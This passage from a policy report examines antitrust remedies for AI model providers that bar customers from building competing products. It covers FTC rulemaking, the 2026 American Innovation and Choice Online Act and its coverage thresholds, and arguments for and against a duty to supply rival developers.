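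The FTC could instead issue a rule treating discrimination as an unfair method of competition. Ramzanali and Rajan expect such a rule to be challenged in court. The agency used the same power in 2024 to ban most no-compete clauses for employees, but a federal judge in Texas struck down that rule before it took effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in 2025.

A court could also order a provider to treat customers alike, but someone would first have to win an antitrust case against that provider, and the order would bind no others. The last option is a voluntary promise. Ramzanali and Rajan doubt that companies would make one without political pressure, or that outsiders would notice violations. OpenAI and Google already allow competing applications, but neither has promised to keep doing so.

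Ramzanali and Wheeler add that state legislatures could act, as California did when it passed its own net neutrality law in 2018. They also report that the European Commission recently decided against extending the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services.

### The American Innovation and Choice Online Act

Brookings suggests the 2022 version of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act as a model. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved that version 16 to 6, according to the *AICOA Coalition Letter*, but it never reached the Senate floor, according to *AICOA Falls to Further Irrelevance in the Age of AI* by the trade group NetChoice. Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar introduced a new version, the U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026), on June 10. It went to the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs, and there is no sign of a vote since.

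One provision in the U.S. Senate's text closely fits the complaint about no-compete clauses. It would bar a covered platform from enforcing its terms in a discriminatory way "among similarly situated business users" if that would materially harm competition. A provider that enforced its ban against one toolmaker but not another might violate it.

But the bill covers a platform only if its owner has average annual revenue of at least $175 billion, and Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. The platform must also reach 34% of Americans over 12, or the same share of households. Truth on the Market's *AICOA Rises From the Grave Still Looking for a Theory of Harm* (2026), a critical commentary, puts 34% of Americans over 12 at about 95 million monthly users. Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple,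 Google, Meta and Microsoft as the companies covered.

Google is therefore the only one of the three leading model providers on the list, and its terms already allow competing applications. Even the Gemini API might not qualify, because far fewer than 95 million people use it directly. A court could still include it by counting it together with Google's consumer services, since the bill combines similar platforms with the same owner.

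| | Neutrality proposal | Senate bill of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Anyone offering a foundation model | Owners of very large platforms with at least $175 billion in average annual revenue |
| Harm to competition | No proof required | Government must prove it for discriminatory terms; for most other bans, the company can escape liability by disproving it |
| Enforcement | Left to Congress | FTC, Justice Department and state attorneys general |
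| Penalty | Left to Congress | 1% to 10% of US revenue during the violation |

A startup could not sue under the Senate bill, but the government could ask a court for a temporary order lasting up to 120 days, which would help a company cut off as suddenly as Windsurf was. The sponsors' fact sheet, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA)*, says the bill would not let agencies dictate how companies develop AI.

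### The case against a duty to supply rivals

Sceptics argue that competition already protects developers. *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) lists 14 leading companies with foundation models in the United States and notes that digital markets often change leaders suddenly, as when Nokia and BlackBerry lost their lead in mobile phones. Barnett, a law professor, compares early intervention to the arrests in the film *Minority Report*, where police detain people for crimes they have not yet committed. His article is about investments and partnerships, not no-compete clauses, but the objection applies equally to a neutrality rule that requires no proof of harm.

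The technology industry makes a similar argument. *The Case Against Outdated AICOA Bill Has Only Gotten Stronger* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group whose members include Google, cites a five-year-old company, presumably Anthropic, that overtook the leading seller of AI to businesses within three years. Its rise shows that a newcomer with billions of dollars can succeed in selling models, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a small toolmaker can succeed against Anthropic.

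Barnett's list of 14 companies also makes the market look more open than it is, because three of them receive 95% of what American companies spend on model access, according to Menlo Ventures' 2026 figures. Ramzanali and Rajan warn that frequent changes in which company leads could produce a "serial monopoly," in which each new leader has power for only a few months but can do lasting damage. So far, though, developers have found alternatives. Brookings quotes the investor Martin Casado's estimate of an "80% chance" that a startup seeking money from his firm uses a Chinese open model.

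A duty to supply rivals could also leave other customers worse off. Suppose that outside developers would pay $400 million a year for a provider's new model, including $100 million from makers of rival applications. Those rivals would use the model to take $500 million in sales from the provider's own application. Ignoring other costs, a provider that can choose its customers would refuse the rivals and earn $300 million from everyone else. If it had to sell to everyone or no one, it would lose $100 million by selling, so it would keep the model for itself, and customers that don't compete with it, such as hospitals and banks, would not get access either.

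These figures are deliberately extreme. A provider that depends on a few large customers, as Anthropic does, would be reluctant to stop selling to developers. But a weaker form of the problem is plausible, because forced sharing reduces the incentive to invest, as Boasberg reasoned in the Facebook case.

Some critics of the Senate bill want stronger antitrust enforcement. Truth on the Market quotes the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who considers underenforcement a serious problem but says competition has "never imposed a requirement that people must sell other people's merchandise." He also objects that rules for designated "gatekeepers" ignore harmful conduct by everyone else, as would happen if Congress regulated Google but not Anthropic. The former FTC official Daniel Francis told senators in 2023 that banning companies from favouring their own products would deter improvements.

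Truth on the Market also cites two reviews of economic research that found that restrictions between suppliers and their customers are usually harmless or beneficial. Both reviews predate generative AI, and many of the benefits arise because a supplier wants its dealers to sell more. Anthropic has the same reason to help a customer that sells legal research, but less reason to help one whose product competes with Claude Code.

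Compliance would also cost money. CCIA reports that the European Commission expected the Digital Markets Act to cost each platform about €1.41 million a year, and that the real cost has been roughly a hundred times higher. Smaller model companies would find such costs harder to bear than Google would. Rules can also become outdated quickly in this industry. WSGR notes that the Justice Department's 2020 complaint about Google's search business did not mention AI, yet the judge's ruling four years later had a separate section on it.

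Stucke and Ezrachi answer that waiting also has risks. They argue that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it, and competition officials told them that their agencies had missed or underestimated the forces that made Google, Amazon and others dominant. The growing combined share of the three leading model providers supports their concern, although none of the three has kept a secure lead.

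The proposal's ban on using customers' non-public information is easier to defend than the rest. It would not force a provider to supply a rival or require anyone to decide which customers are similar. A minimum notice period before a cut-off would also place a fairly small burden on providers. With the 76 days' notice that Cursor had, Windsurf could have arranged other capacity, and Anthropic would still have been free to stop supplying it.

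### What regulators have examined

No competition authority is known to have opened a case about AI providers' bans on competing products or models. The FTC's January 2025 staff report examined partnerships between three cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft) and two model developers (Anthropic and OpenAI), according to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has warned that a few companies could dominate foundation models. In December 2023 it asked for views on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The other investigations Barnett describes mostly concern investments, Nvidia's sales practices and Google's hiring of staff from the chatbot company Character.AI.

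As head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, Gail Slater said the division would watch for conduct that blocks access to critical AI resources, PYMNTS reports. A model could be such a resource, but she did not mention no-compete clauses in the reported remarks.

The FTC seems less concerned about models. In August 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called competition between language model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to their almost weekly releases, according to *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (Casper, 2026). He saw greater risks in chips, power and construction, where existing monopolies could squeeze AI developers. An FTC neutrality rule for models is therefore unlikely while he leads the agency.
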